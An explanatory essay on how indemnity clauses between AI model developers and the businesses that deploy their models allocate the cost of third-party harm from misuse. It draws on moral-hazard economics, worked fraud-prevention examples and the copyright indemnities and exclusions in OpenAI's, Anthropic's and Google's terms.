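# Indemnities Between AI Developers and Deployers and Their Effect on Misuse

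## How AI contracts divide the cost of harm

Most businesses that offer an AI product did not train the model inside it. They pay for access to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, build their own product on it, and accept that company's contract. Part of the contract covers possible lawsuits by third parties seeking money for harm. An indemnity is a promise by one company to bear the other's costs from such a lawsuit. AI companies give indemnities for some claims, mostly over copyright, and require them from their customers for many others, including most claims that arise from misuse.

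Suppose a furniture shop puts a chatbot on its website and pays $500 a month for the model behind it. A stranger gets the chatbot to write convincing refund notices in the shop's name and sends one to a retired teacher, who hands over her bank details and loses $30,000. The police never find the stranger, so the teacher looks for somebody else to sue.

The company that trained the model and sells access to it is the developer. The shop is the deployer, the business that builds the model into its own product or work. Contracts usually call the deployer the "customer". The stranger is an end user, a person who uses the deployer's product. The teacher's lawsuit is a third-party claim, a legal claim by someone outside the contract between the developer and the deployer.

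A contract binds only the parties to it. The teacher signed nothing, so she may sue the shop, the developer or both, and their agreement does not limit what she can claim. Whether she would win depends on negligence and product liability law. The contract matters afterwards, when the two companies work out which of them pays.

### What an indemnity does

Suppose the teacher sues the developer, which the shop has promised to indemnify. The developer first gives notice by writing to the shop about the claim and asking it to take the claim on. This request triggers the shop's duty to defend, which means it must find and pay the developer's lawyers. The shop also has a duty to pay any settlement or judgment.

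Someone also has to control the defence, which means choosing the lawyers and deciding whether to settle. The company paying wants control because it is spending its own money, and the company being sued wants it because its name is on the case. Many contracts give control to the payer. Where a contract is silent, section 2778 of the California Civil Code obliges the payer to defend on request but lets the protected company run its own defence if it prefers. If the protected company shuts the payer out, a judgment is only presumptive evidence against the payer, under a passage of the same section that appears in ConstructionRisk's *Assignee of Contract Indemnification Rights Under a Design Build Contract* (2012). If the payer ignores a request to defend, a loss that the protected company suffers in good faith binds the payer conclusively, under the rule that the court quoted in *United States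 Elevator Corp. v. Pacific Investment Co* (1994).

A company can owe another a legal defence without owing it the damages, or owe the damages without the defence. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield Mfg. Inc* (2008), homeowners had sued a builder and a window supplier that had promised to defend the builder. A jury found that the supplier had not been negligent, and both companies accepted that it therefore owed nothing towards the damages, but the California Supreme Court held that it still had to pay for the builder's defence. TermScout's *Vendor Indemnification Obligations* describes a vendor that agreed to indemnify but not to defend, so its customer must fight the case alone and ask for the money back at the end. The wording of an indemnity also determines when the money arrives. Under the California rules, a company with an indemnity against "liability" can collect as soon as it becomes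 liable, while one with an indemnity against "damages" must first pay them itself, and a small company might fail before it is reimbursed.

Warranties, liability caps and insurance also affect who bears the cost of harm. A warranty is a promise about the product or about conduct, such as that the software works as its manual describes. If the promise proves false, the other party to the contract can claim for its own loss, whether or not any outsider has sued. A liability cap is the most that one party can owe the other. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026), which draws on signed agreements for software that customers rent online, found a cap tied to fees in 99 per cent of them; 96 per cent set it at one times the fees. Some contracts put the indemnity under the cap and others leave it outside, which can matter more than the wording of the indemnity itself. Insurance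 is a promise from a separate company, which takes a premium, assesses the risk and holds reserves against many such risks at once. An indemnity is worth only what the company that gave it can pay when the claim falls due, so the law firm Honigman asks in *AI Insurance Gap* what a vendor's indemnity is worth if no insurance stands behind it.

Together, these terms look lopsided against the furniture shop. If the teacher sues the developer, and the developer spends $50,000 on lawyers and settles for $30,000, a shop with an uncapped customer indemnity (the deployer's promise to cover claims against the developer that arise from the deployer's use) owes $80,000, or more than thirteen years of fees. If she sues the shop instead, the shop will probably recover little from the developer, because the promise developers most often make is an output indemnity, which covers claims that the model's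 output infringes intellectual property but not claims of fraud. Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output* separates infringement risk from "content risk", the risk that the output itself harms people, and warns start-ups that a customer's draft clause may blur the two. If the shop proved that the developer broke some other promise, a cap at twelve months of fees would limit its recovery to $6,000.

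### Four kinds of misuse

Misuse here means using an AI system to cause harm or to break its terms of use. Lawyers use the word for quite different kinds of conduct, and who pays depends on who did what.

Few people would object to making the deployer pay for its own deliberate misuse, as when the shop itself sends out the fake refund notices. TermScout's *Customer Indemnification Obligations* gives the example of a business that uses a vendor's payment software to collect money fraudulently and must then protect the vendor from the victims' claims. Some contracts also remove the cap on liability for the worst conduct. In Common Paper's data, the share of agreements with some unlimited liability rose from 1.1 per cent in 2025 to 10.2 per cent in 2026, typically for conduct such as fraud, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. But a fraudulent deployer may have no money left by the time anyone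 tries to collect.

The teacher's case, deliberate misuse by an end user, is much harder. The shop meant no harm, but it will probably owe the developer anyway because the usual trigger is so wide. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, read the public terms of 86 generative AI tools and found 75 that required the user to indemnify the provider. Of these, 85 per cent attached the duty to a breach of the terms and 80 per cent to use of the service generally. A duty triggered by use does not depend on fault, so a shop that agrees to it in effect insures the developer against harm caused by strangers.

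There is a case for putting the risk on the shop, which decides what the chatbot may talk about, can see odd conversations and can block the people who start them. But the developer trained the model, and unlike any single shop, it sees the same trick tried against many deployers at once. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *AI Deliverables and Liability*, argues that risk should sit with the party best placed to understand, control and mitigate it. That principle works well in the case of the payment fraudster but helps much less here, because each company controls some of the precautions.

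Now suppose the shop switched off the developer's content filter because it kept blocking questions about wood stain and solvents. Even though the shop meant no harm, it may have less protection than a deployer that left the filter on. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared the terms of nine AI coding tools and noted that OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity from business customers who disabled or ignored its safety features. Such a clause is a misuse exclusion, which cancels an indemnity when the harm came from misuse. It also makes the indemnity conditional, because it protects only customers who have taken the stated precautions. Compliance is easier to verify than with a general duty to behave well, because either company can check afterwards whether the filter was on.

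Careless use leaves no such record, for example when an employee forwards a chatbot's answer without reading it or a firm puts AI-written code into service untested. For the code, Morgan Lewis would make the vendor responsible for security flaws in what it delivered and tested, and the customer responsible once it changes the code without checking it again or runs it in an untested environment. Standard terms tend to divide the risk less finely. According to Treude, GitHub makes users of its Copilot coding assistant fully responsible for its suggestions, including for whether they infringe somebody's rights. Disputes will often be entirely about how much checking is enough.

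### How common the clauses are

The most cited numbers on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts using AI, with contract professionals checking its work. Olga Mack, a lawyer affiliated with Stanford's CodeX centre for legal informatics, compared a selection of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary online software contracts in TermScout's database. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Stanford, 2025) gives most of the results, and a companion article, *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (2025), gives the figure for intellectual-property indemnities in ordinary software contracts.

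| Term | AI vendors | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Vendor caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor indemnifies against third-party intellectual-property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

AI vendors differ from other software vendors mainly in promising less. They are a little over half as likely to offer the intellectual-property indemnity, and less than half as likely to commit to legal compliance or to guarantee that their products work as documented. Liability caps are the least distinctive part of their contracts. Software vendors were limiting their own liability long before generative AI, and the two groups differ by only seven percentage points in how often they use caps.

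These figures deserve some caution. Mack describes the AI contracts as a "sampling" from a database of thousands of agreements but does not say how many there were, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 33 per cent figure. She also does not separate model developers from companies that only sell software with AI in it. She has since become chief executive of TermScout, which sells contract ratings.

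Indemnities also differ between the vendor's opening form and the version that both sides finally sign. In TermScout's wider software data, about half of 572 vendor forms contained an indemnity from the vendor, compared with 99 per cent of 100 forms drafted by customers and nearly all of 79 negotiated contracts. So a large buyer who asks for an indemnity generally gets one. Buyers are less successful at removing the indemnities they give, which appeared in 85 per cent of 614 vendor forms and 72 per cent of 95 negotiated contracts. But negotiation did change what those indemnities covered. In vendors' forms they most often covered breach of contract and the customer's use of the service, while in negotiated contracts they most often covered intellectual-property claims and the customer's own content. If AI contracts follow the same pattern, a bank can negotiate to reduce its liability for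 a stranger's misuse, but the furniture shop that clicked "I agree" cannot.

TermScout's *The 2026 Contract Trust Report* (2026) describes indemnities narrowing during 2025 as vendors split intellectual-property protection into separate terms for inputs, training and outputs. Mack makes the same argument in Above the Law's *From Boilerplate to Architecture* (2026) and advises lawyers to look for risk in definitions, use restrictions and audit rights as well as in the indemnity. Neither gives new percentages to compare with those of 2025.

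Newman and Sawicki found that only two of the 86 tools they studied, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, had public terms that protected the user against infringement claims over output. About 84 per cent capped damages, and 98 per cent excluded or limited warranties. This is the most transparent of the counts, because at least two research assistants coded each document and the authors then resolved differences. However, it is limited to terms collected between January and May 2025, and it excludes the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and enterprise products that rely on private contracts. It therefore describes the terms a small deployer gets by default, and larger companies may well get better ones.

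One in five of the signed online software contracts in Common Paper's data for the year to June 2026 contained a negotiated edit about AI, up from under 4 per cent in 2024. Vendors used many of these edits to make customers responsible for what the AI produces. One argument for this is that the customer configures the AI and should therefore answer for its output. *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) found far less change. Terms specific to AI remained rare in the more than 670 technology agreements from public filings that it covered. The two collections cover different companies, and Common Paper's consists of deals on its own standard form, which already contains an AI clause for the parties to edit.

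All of these counts show who pays for harm, not whether the clauses prevent it. A customer indemnity might push the shop to restrict its chatbot to questions about orders, or the shop might never read the clause and change nothing. The developer might even watch for fraud a little less closely because it knows someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. A clause reduces misuse only if it leads someone to take a precaution they would otherwise have skipped. If it doesn't, the teacher still loses her $30,000, and the clause only changes which company is liable.

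## How a promise to pay changes each side's precautions

Moral hazard can affect whichever company an indemnity protects. Economists have studied it mostly through insurance, which works in much the same way.

### Why people with cover take less care

Insurers used the term "moral hazard" long before economists did. Kenneth Arrow, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), treated moral hazard as one of the practical limits on insurance. Ideally an insurer covers only events outside the customer's control, but in practice these can't be perfectly separated from events the customer can influence. A householder has little control over most fires, but carelessness makes them more likely, and arson is possible. Arrow focused mainly on medicine, where insured patients tend to use more treatment, and he did not think the problem weakened the case for offering many more kinds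 of insurance.

Mark Pauly replied in 1968 with a comment, *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. A patient with full cover asks for treatment as though it were free, and everyone who buys the same insurance shares the cost. They would all be better off if everyone used less, but each of them gains by using more, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Pauly attributed this to "rational economic behavior", not "moral perfidy", and concluded that the best policy may leave some expenses uninsured. A brief history of the same title from Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, quotes Arrow's reply accepting that complete insurance is no longer ideal once insurance changes how much people use.

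The same thing can happen when a developer indemnifies all its customers and recovers the cost through its prices. If one of 1,000 deployers on such terms stops reading its chatbot's logs, and this adds $300,000 to expected claims, its own bill rises by about $300.

Insurers have several ways to keep customers careful. A deductible leaves the customer with the first part of every loss, and coinsurance leaves the customer with a percentage of the loss. Insurers can also inspect before they sell a policy. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics gives the example of a fire insurer that checks the alarm and sprinklers. A condition makes payment depend on a precaution, such as keeping the alarm switched on. An exclusion removes some causes of loss from coverage, such as arson by the owner. Conditional indemnities and misuse exclusions serve the same purposes in AI contracts.

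How well this works depends on whether the insurer can observe the customer's care. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses the two cases separately, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out the difference for people who might injure others. An insurer that can observe care can charge careless customers more, so it can sell full cover and customers still take the right precautions. An insurer that cannot observe care sells only partial cover, because a fully covered customer would take no care and the premium would have to reflect that. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) make the same point about whole markets, in which insurers typically sell incomplete cover because complete cover would leave nobody with a reason to avoid the accident.

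Perfect sight is rare, so it matters what imperfect evidence is worth. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modelled an agent (here, the insured) who chooses a hidden level of effort *a*, after which agent and insurer divide an outcome *x*. Under the best contract the insured's share, *s(x)*, satisfies:

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

G and U are the utility that the insurer and the insured get from money, and f(x, a) is the probability of outcome *x* given effort *a*. λ depends on the least the insured will accept, and μ on how hard it is to motivate effort that nobody sees. If effort were visible, μ would be zero and the contract could be designed just to share risk. The final ratio is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The more strongly an outcome suggests carelessness, the more money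 the insured should lose. Holmstrom derives the deductible from this, since any accident suggests at least a little carelessness and should therefore cost the insured something. He also proves that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can leave both parties better off.

One useful way to judge a trigger in an AI indemnity is by how strongly it indicates that the deployer was careless. A log showing that a furniture shop switched off its chatbot's content filter is strong evidence of carelessness. A stranger getting a scam message out of the chatbot is weak evidence, because that can happen to a careful shop too. A misuse exclusion that applies to any misuse of the product therefore penalises the deployer on weak evidence.

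People insured against liability lack a reason for caution that people insured against fire still have. A householder with full fire cover still does not want a fire that could kill the family. That personal fear is missing when the loss falls on strangers, as it did on the retired teacher. Parsons argues in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* that moral hazard takes on extra dimensions when third parties suffer the harm, and that the resulting uncertainty accounts for a substantial part of insurers' difficulties with liability.

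### When both sides can prevent the harm

Unlike a fire insurer, which can do little to stop a fire, a developer can do a great deal to stop people misusing its model. An indemnity therefore has to preserve both the developer's and the deployer's incentives to prevent misuse. Economists have studied this problem in product warranties and call it two-sided, or double, moral hazard.

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, modelled a product whose performance depends on what both the buyer and the seller do. A buyer with a complete warranty has less reason to treat the product gently, and a seller who gives no warranty has less reason to build it well. Because the two choose separately, the best warranty covers only part of the loss. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, attribute the problem to the fact that buyers cannot readily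 observe the quality built into the product and sellers cannot observe how carefully buyers use it. They use this to explain why cover usually shrinks over time and expires long before the product wears out. Under certain conditions, a two-period warranty can achieve the result the parties would reach if nothing were hidden.

Deployers and developers can't fully see each other's precautions. A deployer can't tell how hard the developer tried to break its own model before release. The developer sees the requests that pass through its servers, but not whether anyone at the deployer reads the complaints.

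### An invented example

In a fictional example, a payments company builds a developer's model into its customer messages. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals will use the system to defraud outsiders of $10m. The developer can install a fraud filter and the deployer can monitor conversations, and each precaution costs $220,000 a year. Either one alone cuts the chance of fraud to 6 per cent, and both together cut it to 3 per cent.

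With no precautions, the expected cost is 10 per cent of $10m, or $1m. With one, it is $600,000 in expected harm plus $220,000 for the precaution, or $820,000. With both, it is $300,000 plus $440,000, or $740,000. Both companies should therefore act, but each considers only its own costs and takes its precaution only if that saves it more than $220,000. The table gives those savings under five contracts, taking the other company's behaviour as given and assuming that victims recover their full losses and both companies can pay.

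| Who bears the loss | Developer saves by filtering | Deployer saves by monitoring | Who acts | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, unconditionally | $400,000 | $0 | Developer | $0.82m |
| Deployer | $0 | $400,000 | Deployer | $0.82m |
| Half each | $200,000 | $200,000 | Neither | $1.00m |
| Developer if the deployer monitors, otherwise the deployer | $300,000 | $600,000 | Both | $0.74m |
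| As in the row above, but with 30% of the harm excluded as misuse | $210,000 | $820,000 | Deployer | $0.82m |

An unconditional indemnity from the developer leads the developer to take precautions and the deployer to neglect them. An indemnity from the deployer for the whole loss does the reverse. Neither is obviously better, since the two precautions are equally useful with these numbers.

An equal split produces the worst result, because neither company takes its precaution. Acting alone would reduce the expected loss by $400,000 and save the company half of that, which is $20,000 less than the precaution costs. If the other company were already acting, a second precaution would reduce the expected loss by only $300,000, and the saving would fall to $150,000. No other split gets both companies to act either. A company will pay $220,000 for the second precaution only if it bears more than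 73 per cent of the loss, and two companies cannot both bear that much.

Attaching a condition to the indemnity avoids this problem by making each company bear the whole loss from its own carelessness. If the indemnity applies only when the deployer monitors, a deployer that skips monitoring saves $220,000 but takes on at least $600,000 of expected loss, so it monitors. The developer then knows it will have to pay for any fraud under the indemnity, so it installs the filter. Microsoft's copyright commitment, which requires customers to use certain safeguards, has this general form.

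Compared with an unconditional indemnity, one that requires monitoring costs the deployer $220,000 and saves the developer $300,000, so a discount between those amounts leaves both better off. This arrangement requires that somebody can check whether monitoring took place.

A misuse exclusion can undo the benefit of the monitoring condition. If the exclusion covers a share *m* of the harm, the developer pays only for the remaining 1 − *m*. When the deployer monitors, the filter then saves the developer (1 − *m*) × $300,000. Once *m* passes about 27 per cent, that saving is less than the filter's $220,000 cost, and the developer stops filtering. The deployer keeps monitoring because it would otherwise lose the whole indemnity, but the chance of the fraud doubles from 3 to 6 per cent.

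That calculation assumes the filter prevents excluded and covered harm equally well. If the filter works only against fraud and the exclusion covers all fraud, the developer pays for none of the harm the filter would prevent and has no financial reason to install it. Without the monitoring condition, the exclusion only divides the loss between the companies, so excluding half the harm returns them to the equal split, where neither acts.

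An indemnity's effect on misuse depends heavily on what it excludes. Excluding only the deployer's own fraud does little harm, since the deployer can prevent that fraud by not committing it. Excluding anything a stranger does with the product reduces the developer's incentive to make the product harder to abuse.

### Deployers that cannot pay

Unlike the payments company in the example, many deployers do not have $10m to lose. A company is judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay the damages it owes, so damages deter it less. Shavell describes a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm and will treat that liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care, and take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm they caused.

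Suppose the deployer is instead a start-up that is liable for the whole loss but can pay only $1m. Monitoring would reduce its chance of paying that $1m from 10 to 6 per cent, saving it an expected $40,000, but would cost $220,000, so it does not monitor. The developer bears none of the loss and does not filter. The expected cost returns to $1.00m, of which $900,000 is uncompensated losses to victims. On these numbers, a deployer needs at least $5.5m at stake before monitoring pays for itself.

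Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, where a careful party owes nothing, than under strict liability, where care only makes liability less likely. In the example, if monitoring freed the deployer from liability, it would start to monitor once it had $2.2m to lose. Customer indemnities usually apply to any use of the service, careful or not, so they don't offer this exemption.

Insurance will not solve this by itself, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. A government could make cover compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the start-up monitors, it can charge $400,000 less to one that does, and the start-up will monitor. If it cannot, the start-up pays the same premium either way and loses nothing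 by being careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. Ransomware cover offers the closest test of whether insurers do check.

Another remedy on Shavell's list is to extend liability to someone with money who can influence the risk. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when that should be the product's maker. Its main example was guns, and at the time American courts generally refused to make manufacturers pay for harm that customers deliberately caused. In the model, the maker chooses how safe to make the product, the customer chooses how carefully to use it, and an accident or crime does damage *d* to an outsider. If the customer has at least *d*, the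 customer should bear the liability alone. If the customer has only *w*, which is less than *d*, the customer should pay *w* and the maker should pay the rest, a rule Hay and Spier call residual-manufacturer liability. The customer still takes too little care, but together the two now bear the full cost of the harm. The maker therefore has a reason to design a safer product, and the price rises to reflect the damage the product does.

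In the start-up's case, if victims can recover the other $9m from the developer, the filter saves the developer 4 per cent of $9m, or $360,000. The developer installs it, and the expected cost falls to $0.82m, but the start-up still does not monitor.

A customer indemnity does not change that result. If the victims sue the developer for the whole $10m and the developer seeks repayment from the start-up, it collects $1m and bears the other $9m. The indemnity shifts the whole loss only when the customer can pay all of it, and in that case the developer loses its reason to filter.

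Hay and Spier also show, with a deliberately extreme example, how residual liability can backfire. A product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers do no harm with it and value it at $12.99, while the other 1 per cent each do $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the maker has to pay for the harm and cannot tell the buyers apart, it must add $3 to the price. The harmless buyers won't pay $13, so they leave, and the price climbs to $310 for the harmful buyers who remain. Without the maker's liability, everyone would have bought at $10, and society would have been better off.

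The result depends on dangerous customers caring less about price than safe ones. If they care more, residual liability is always better than liability for customers alone. When makers cannot tell which customers could pay damages, those who could pay end up buying products that are safer than they need to be, because a cheaper product would carry a surcharge for other customers' unpaid claims. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is worth this drawback only where enough customers are insolvent.

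These objections look weaker for AI models than for guns. A gun maker cannot control what happens after the sale, as Hay and Spier point out. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see the traffic, charge risky customers more and cut some of them off. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download is in the same position as the gun maker.

### When the allocation would not matter

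Hay and Spier would leave a solvent customer to bear the loss alone because buyers in their model can see exactly how safe a product is before they pay for it. The developer in the worked example does nothing when a solvent deployer bears the whole loss, but a payments company that could see the fraud filter working would offer up to $300,000 for it, and the developer would accept anything over $220,000. Real deployers have less information, since few AI vendors even warrant that the product matches its documentation.

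The choice of which company to make liable would not affect precautions if four conditions held. Both companies would have to be able to see each other's precautions and pay what they owed. Bargaining would have to cost less than the $80,000 a year that they save by taking both precautions instead of one. One company or the other would also have to bear the victims' losses in full. They would then write both precautions into the contract, and the price would determine who paid for them. Hay and Spier note that something close to this happens when a product injures its own buyer, because buyer and maker share all the costs and both want to keep them down.

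The teacher takes no part in that negotiation. Suppose victims recover only half of their losses, because many never learn where the message came from or cannot afford to sue. Even two companies that cooperate perfectly then face an expected total cost of $500,000 if they do nothing, $520,000 with one precaution and $590,000 with both. Doing nothing is cheapest, and no indemnity between them will change that. On these numbers, victims must recover at least 55 per cent of their losses before the companies would take even one precaution.

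Bargaining is not cheap either, and a customer as small as the furniture shop has to take the standard terms.

### What the example leaves out

The numbers in this example were chosen to make the problem visible, and other numbers would make it less severe. One filter usually protects many deployers. If ten identical payments companies use the same model, the filter costs the developer $22,000 for each of them, and the developer will install the filter even if it bears only a tenth of the losses. Both sides would then act under an unconditional contract that puts 80 per cent of the loss on the deployer and 20 per cent on the developer.

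Reputation also gives companies a reason to take precautions, because a developer whose model appears in news coverage of a fraud may lose customers regardless of who pays the victims. Under the equal split, both companies would take their precautions if each incident also cost each of them more than about $2.3m in lost business.

Legal costs weaken the case for conditional indemnities. Hay and Spier leave these costs out of their formal analysis, as the example does, but a condition gives the companies another issue to dispute, whether the deployer really monitored. The condition saves $80,000 a year and the fraud now happens in 3 per cent of years, so the dispute would have to cost about $2.7m per incident to cancel the gain. That is unlikely for a $10m fraud, but for a claim the size of the teacher's, legal fees could easily exceed the loss.

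The example also assumes that companies care only about averages. A small firm that one lawsuit could put out of business may value the security of an indemnity, even if the indemnity makes it slightly less careful. Arrow's case for insurance rests on this kind of benefit.

In a rare catastrophe, the developer may be judgment-proof too. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100m in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, if an AI system had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100bn of harm, the expected loss would be $10m a year. A developer that could pay at most $1bn would take only $100,000 of that into account. Shifting liability between developer and deployer cannot close that gap, because neither could pay for the harm. Shavell suggests direct safety regulation for such cases, because a company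 has to follow the rules whether or not it could pay for a disaster. But the regulator needs to know which precautions to require.

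## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise their customers

The cheapest contract in the $10m example made the developer pay for a fraud only if the deployer had taken a stated precaution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their customers a similar conditional indemnity for copyright claims. Their indemnities do not cover fraud, and OpenAI and Anthropic require the deployer to indemnify them when a dishonest end user gets them sued.

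The copyright cover dates from 2023. Microsoft first protected users of its GitHub Copilot coding tool, then extended the promise to its other Copilot products. IBM made a similar offer on September 28, Google followed in October, and OpenAI then announced a "copyright shield" for its business customers, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. The offers came so close together that the four companies seem to have been competing for nervous corporate buyers.

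### Cover for infringement claims

Under its current *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, OpenAI covers the claim if somebody sues a customer because the model's output infringes their intellectual property. The promise applies to companies that use the API, through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model, and to subscribers to ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. The clause omits ChatGPT Business, although the same part of the terms deals with that plan.

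A separate contract, OpenAI's Services Agreement, removes the cap. Section 13.1 of the version that took effect on May 31, 2025 adopts the output indemnity and exempts it from any limit on liability. OpenAI also may not materially weaken the indemnity without the customer's written agreement. On paper, a furniture shop paying $500 a month therefore has unlimited cover if a novelist claims that its chatbot's answers reproduce her work.

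OpenAI has since issued a newer Services Agreement, effective January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The passages ConductAtlas quotes on ownership of output, refunds and indirect damages match the 2025 wording, and the service's summary still describes a cap of twelve months' fees. None of the quoted passages comes from the indemnity section, so a deployer signing now should compare section 13 in the two versions.

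Under section K.1 of its undated *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends a customer against claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or the resulting output, violates someone's intellectual property, and pays any judgment or any settlement it has approved. This indemnity expressly covers the data Anthropic used to train its models, and section L.3 exempts it from the liability cap. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also mentioned training data. Section 13.1 of the 2025 agreement that replaced them refers only to claims that "the Services" infringe, so cover for training data now depends on how broadly that term is read.

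Google makes two promises, one for training data and one for generated output, and Google Cloud tells customers that they receive both automatically through its public terms. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces an undated copy of the output clause that uses the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model". On May 29, 2026, Google Cloud changed that term to "Modified Google Model" and replaced its definition, so the clause now in force may treat customised models a little differently.

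In that copy, Google covers only unmodified output from paid use of services on a published list. The list dated April 22, 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026), which has since been replaced, included the Gemini, Imagen and Veo models, Gemini in Google Workspace and the enterprise version of the research tool NotebookLM. Google's platform also offers models from other companies, and Google Cloud counts more than 200 models in its catalogue, but the output clause covers only Google's own models and customised versions of them. Two deployers on the same platform can therefore have quite different protection, depending on which model they choose.

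All three developers attach exclusions. The table sets OpenAI's six beside the equivalent rules at Anthropic and Google.

| What happened | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe | No cover, even if only an end user knew | No cover | No cover |
| Customer disabled or ignored filters, citations or similar tools | No cover, even if the customer merely never used them | No express rule | No cover |
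| Someone changed the output or combined it with other companies' products | No cover | No cover | No cover for changed output |
| Customer had no right to the data it supplied | No cover | No cover for any claim arising from the customer's data | No cover if the customer used the data to customise the model |
| Trademark claim over output used in trade | No cover | No cover | No cover |
| Output came from another company's product or model | No cover | No cover | No cover |
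| Customer used a patented invention contained in the output | No express rule | No cover | No express rule |
| Customer kept using the output after the rights holder complained | No express rule | No express rule | No cover |

These indemnities exclude careless as well as deliberate infringement, because they deny cover to a customer that "should have known" about it. A marketing team might ask for a cartoon mouse in red shorts and put the result on a billboard without meaning to copy anyone, and an arbitrator could still find that it should have known. OpenAI's version also counts what end users knew, so a deployer can lose its cover because one of them asked for the text of a bestseller.

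The exclusion for unused safety features is a fairer test of whether the deployer took care, but it is strict. Under OpenAI's wording, a deployer that left one relevant feature off might lose cover even for an infringement claim that the feature would not have prevented. A company with a lot at stake will turn on every safety feature it knows about.

Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion for combinations would leave API customers with almost no indemnity. Deployers put a model's output into their own products, so nearly every answer that reaches an end user appears "in combination with" something OpenAI did not supply. An arbitrator would therefore probably look for a narrower reading.

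Anthropic's indemnity has no filter condition, but it covers only use that complies with Anthropic's terms. Its exclusions apply "to the extent" that a claim arises from the excluded conduct, so a customer that caused a fifth of the problem should keep four-fifths of its cover. Under OpenAI's and Google's terms, an exclusion that applies removes the output indemnity altogether.

Indemnities usually don't cover new products. OpenAI excludes its beta services and Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers may not use the tool to reproduce a real person's voice without consent. The Workspace terms that Google (2026) updated on October 12 exclude preview features from every Google indemnity and limit Google's liability for them to $25,000 or the contract's ordinary cap, whichever is lower. Developers have had the least time to learn how people abuse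 these new products, and customers who try them early usually have to pay for any claims themselves.

### What customers promise in return

Under section 13.2 of the 2025 Services Agreement, the customer must defend and indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to use that violates the agreement, to the customer's own applications, or to "Customer Content". The reference to applications matters most to a deployer, because a chatbot built on OpenAI's model is a customer application and OpenAI can therefore seek indemnity without having to prove a breach. The section contains no exception for claims that OpenAI's own fault helped to cause.

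OpenAI's older Business Terms made the customer cover claims related to "Input", meaning what the customer and its end users typed. The 2025 terms refer instead to "Customer Content", which the older terms defined as input and output together. If the phrase kept that meaning in 2025, customers now also cover claims about what the model wrote.

If an author sues both OpenAI and a deployer over the same chatbot answer, OpenAI must cover the deployer because the claim is about infringing output, and the deployer must cover OpenAI because the claim relates to Customer Content. OpenAI's service terms prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict, which probably resolves this in the deployer's favour, but a careful customer would ask for a sentence in the contract making that clear.

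Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity than OpenAI does. Section K.2 covers claims related to inputs and other data from the customer or its end users, and claims related to use that violates Anthropic's usage policy, its service-specific terms or a few restrictions, such as the ban on building a competing product. It does not mention the customer's applications. Suppose a customer's chatbot gives a well-meaning gardener dangerous advice about mixing weedkillers, and the gardener sues the developer. An OpenAI customer would owe an indemnity because the advice came through its application. An Anthropic customer probably would not, unless an arbitrator decided that the claim "related to" the gardener's question.

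Customers take on more liability when they use AI agents. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them in proportion to the risk. A deployer that fails to supervise them has arguably violated the agreement and triggered its obligation to indemnify OpenAI. Google appears to be moving the same way. In October 2026 it extended its use restrictions to AI agents and widened its indemnity clause to include breaches involving them, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas.

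### Careless safeguards and Anthropic's exclusion

Under section K.3 of Anthropic's terms, neither Anthropic nor its customer has to defend or indemnify the other to the extent that the underlying allegation arises from the protected company's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. It matters a great deal to deployers whether these exceptions would apply if Anthropic released a model with a weak fraud filter because nobody had tested the filter properly.

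Failing to test a filter is clearly not fraud. It might be wilful misconduct if staff knew about a particular way around the filter and decided not to fix it, but a deployer would need internal documents to prove that. A breach of the agreement is also hard to find, because Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and promises no particular safeguard. Its most relevant promise is in section D.1, where each side agrees to obey the laws that apply to it.

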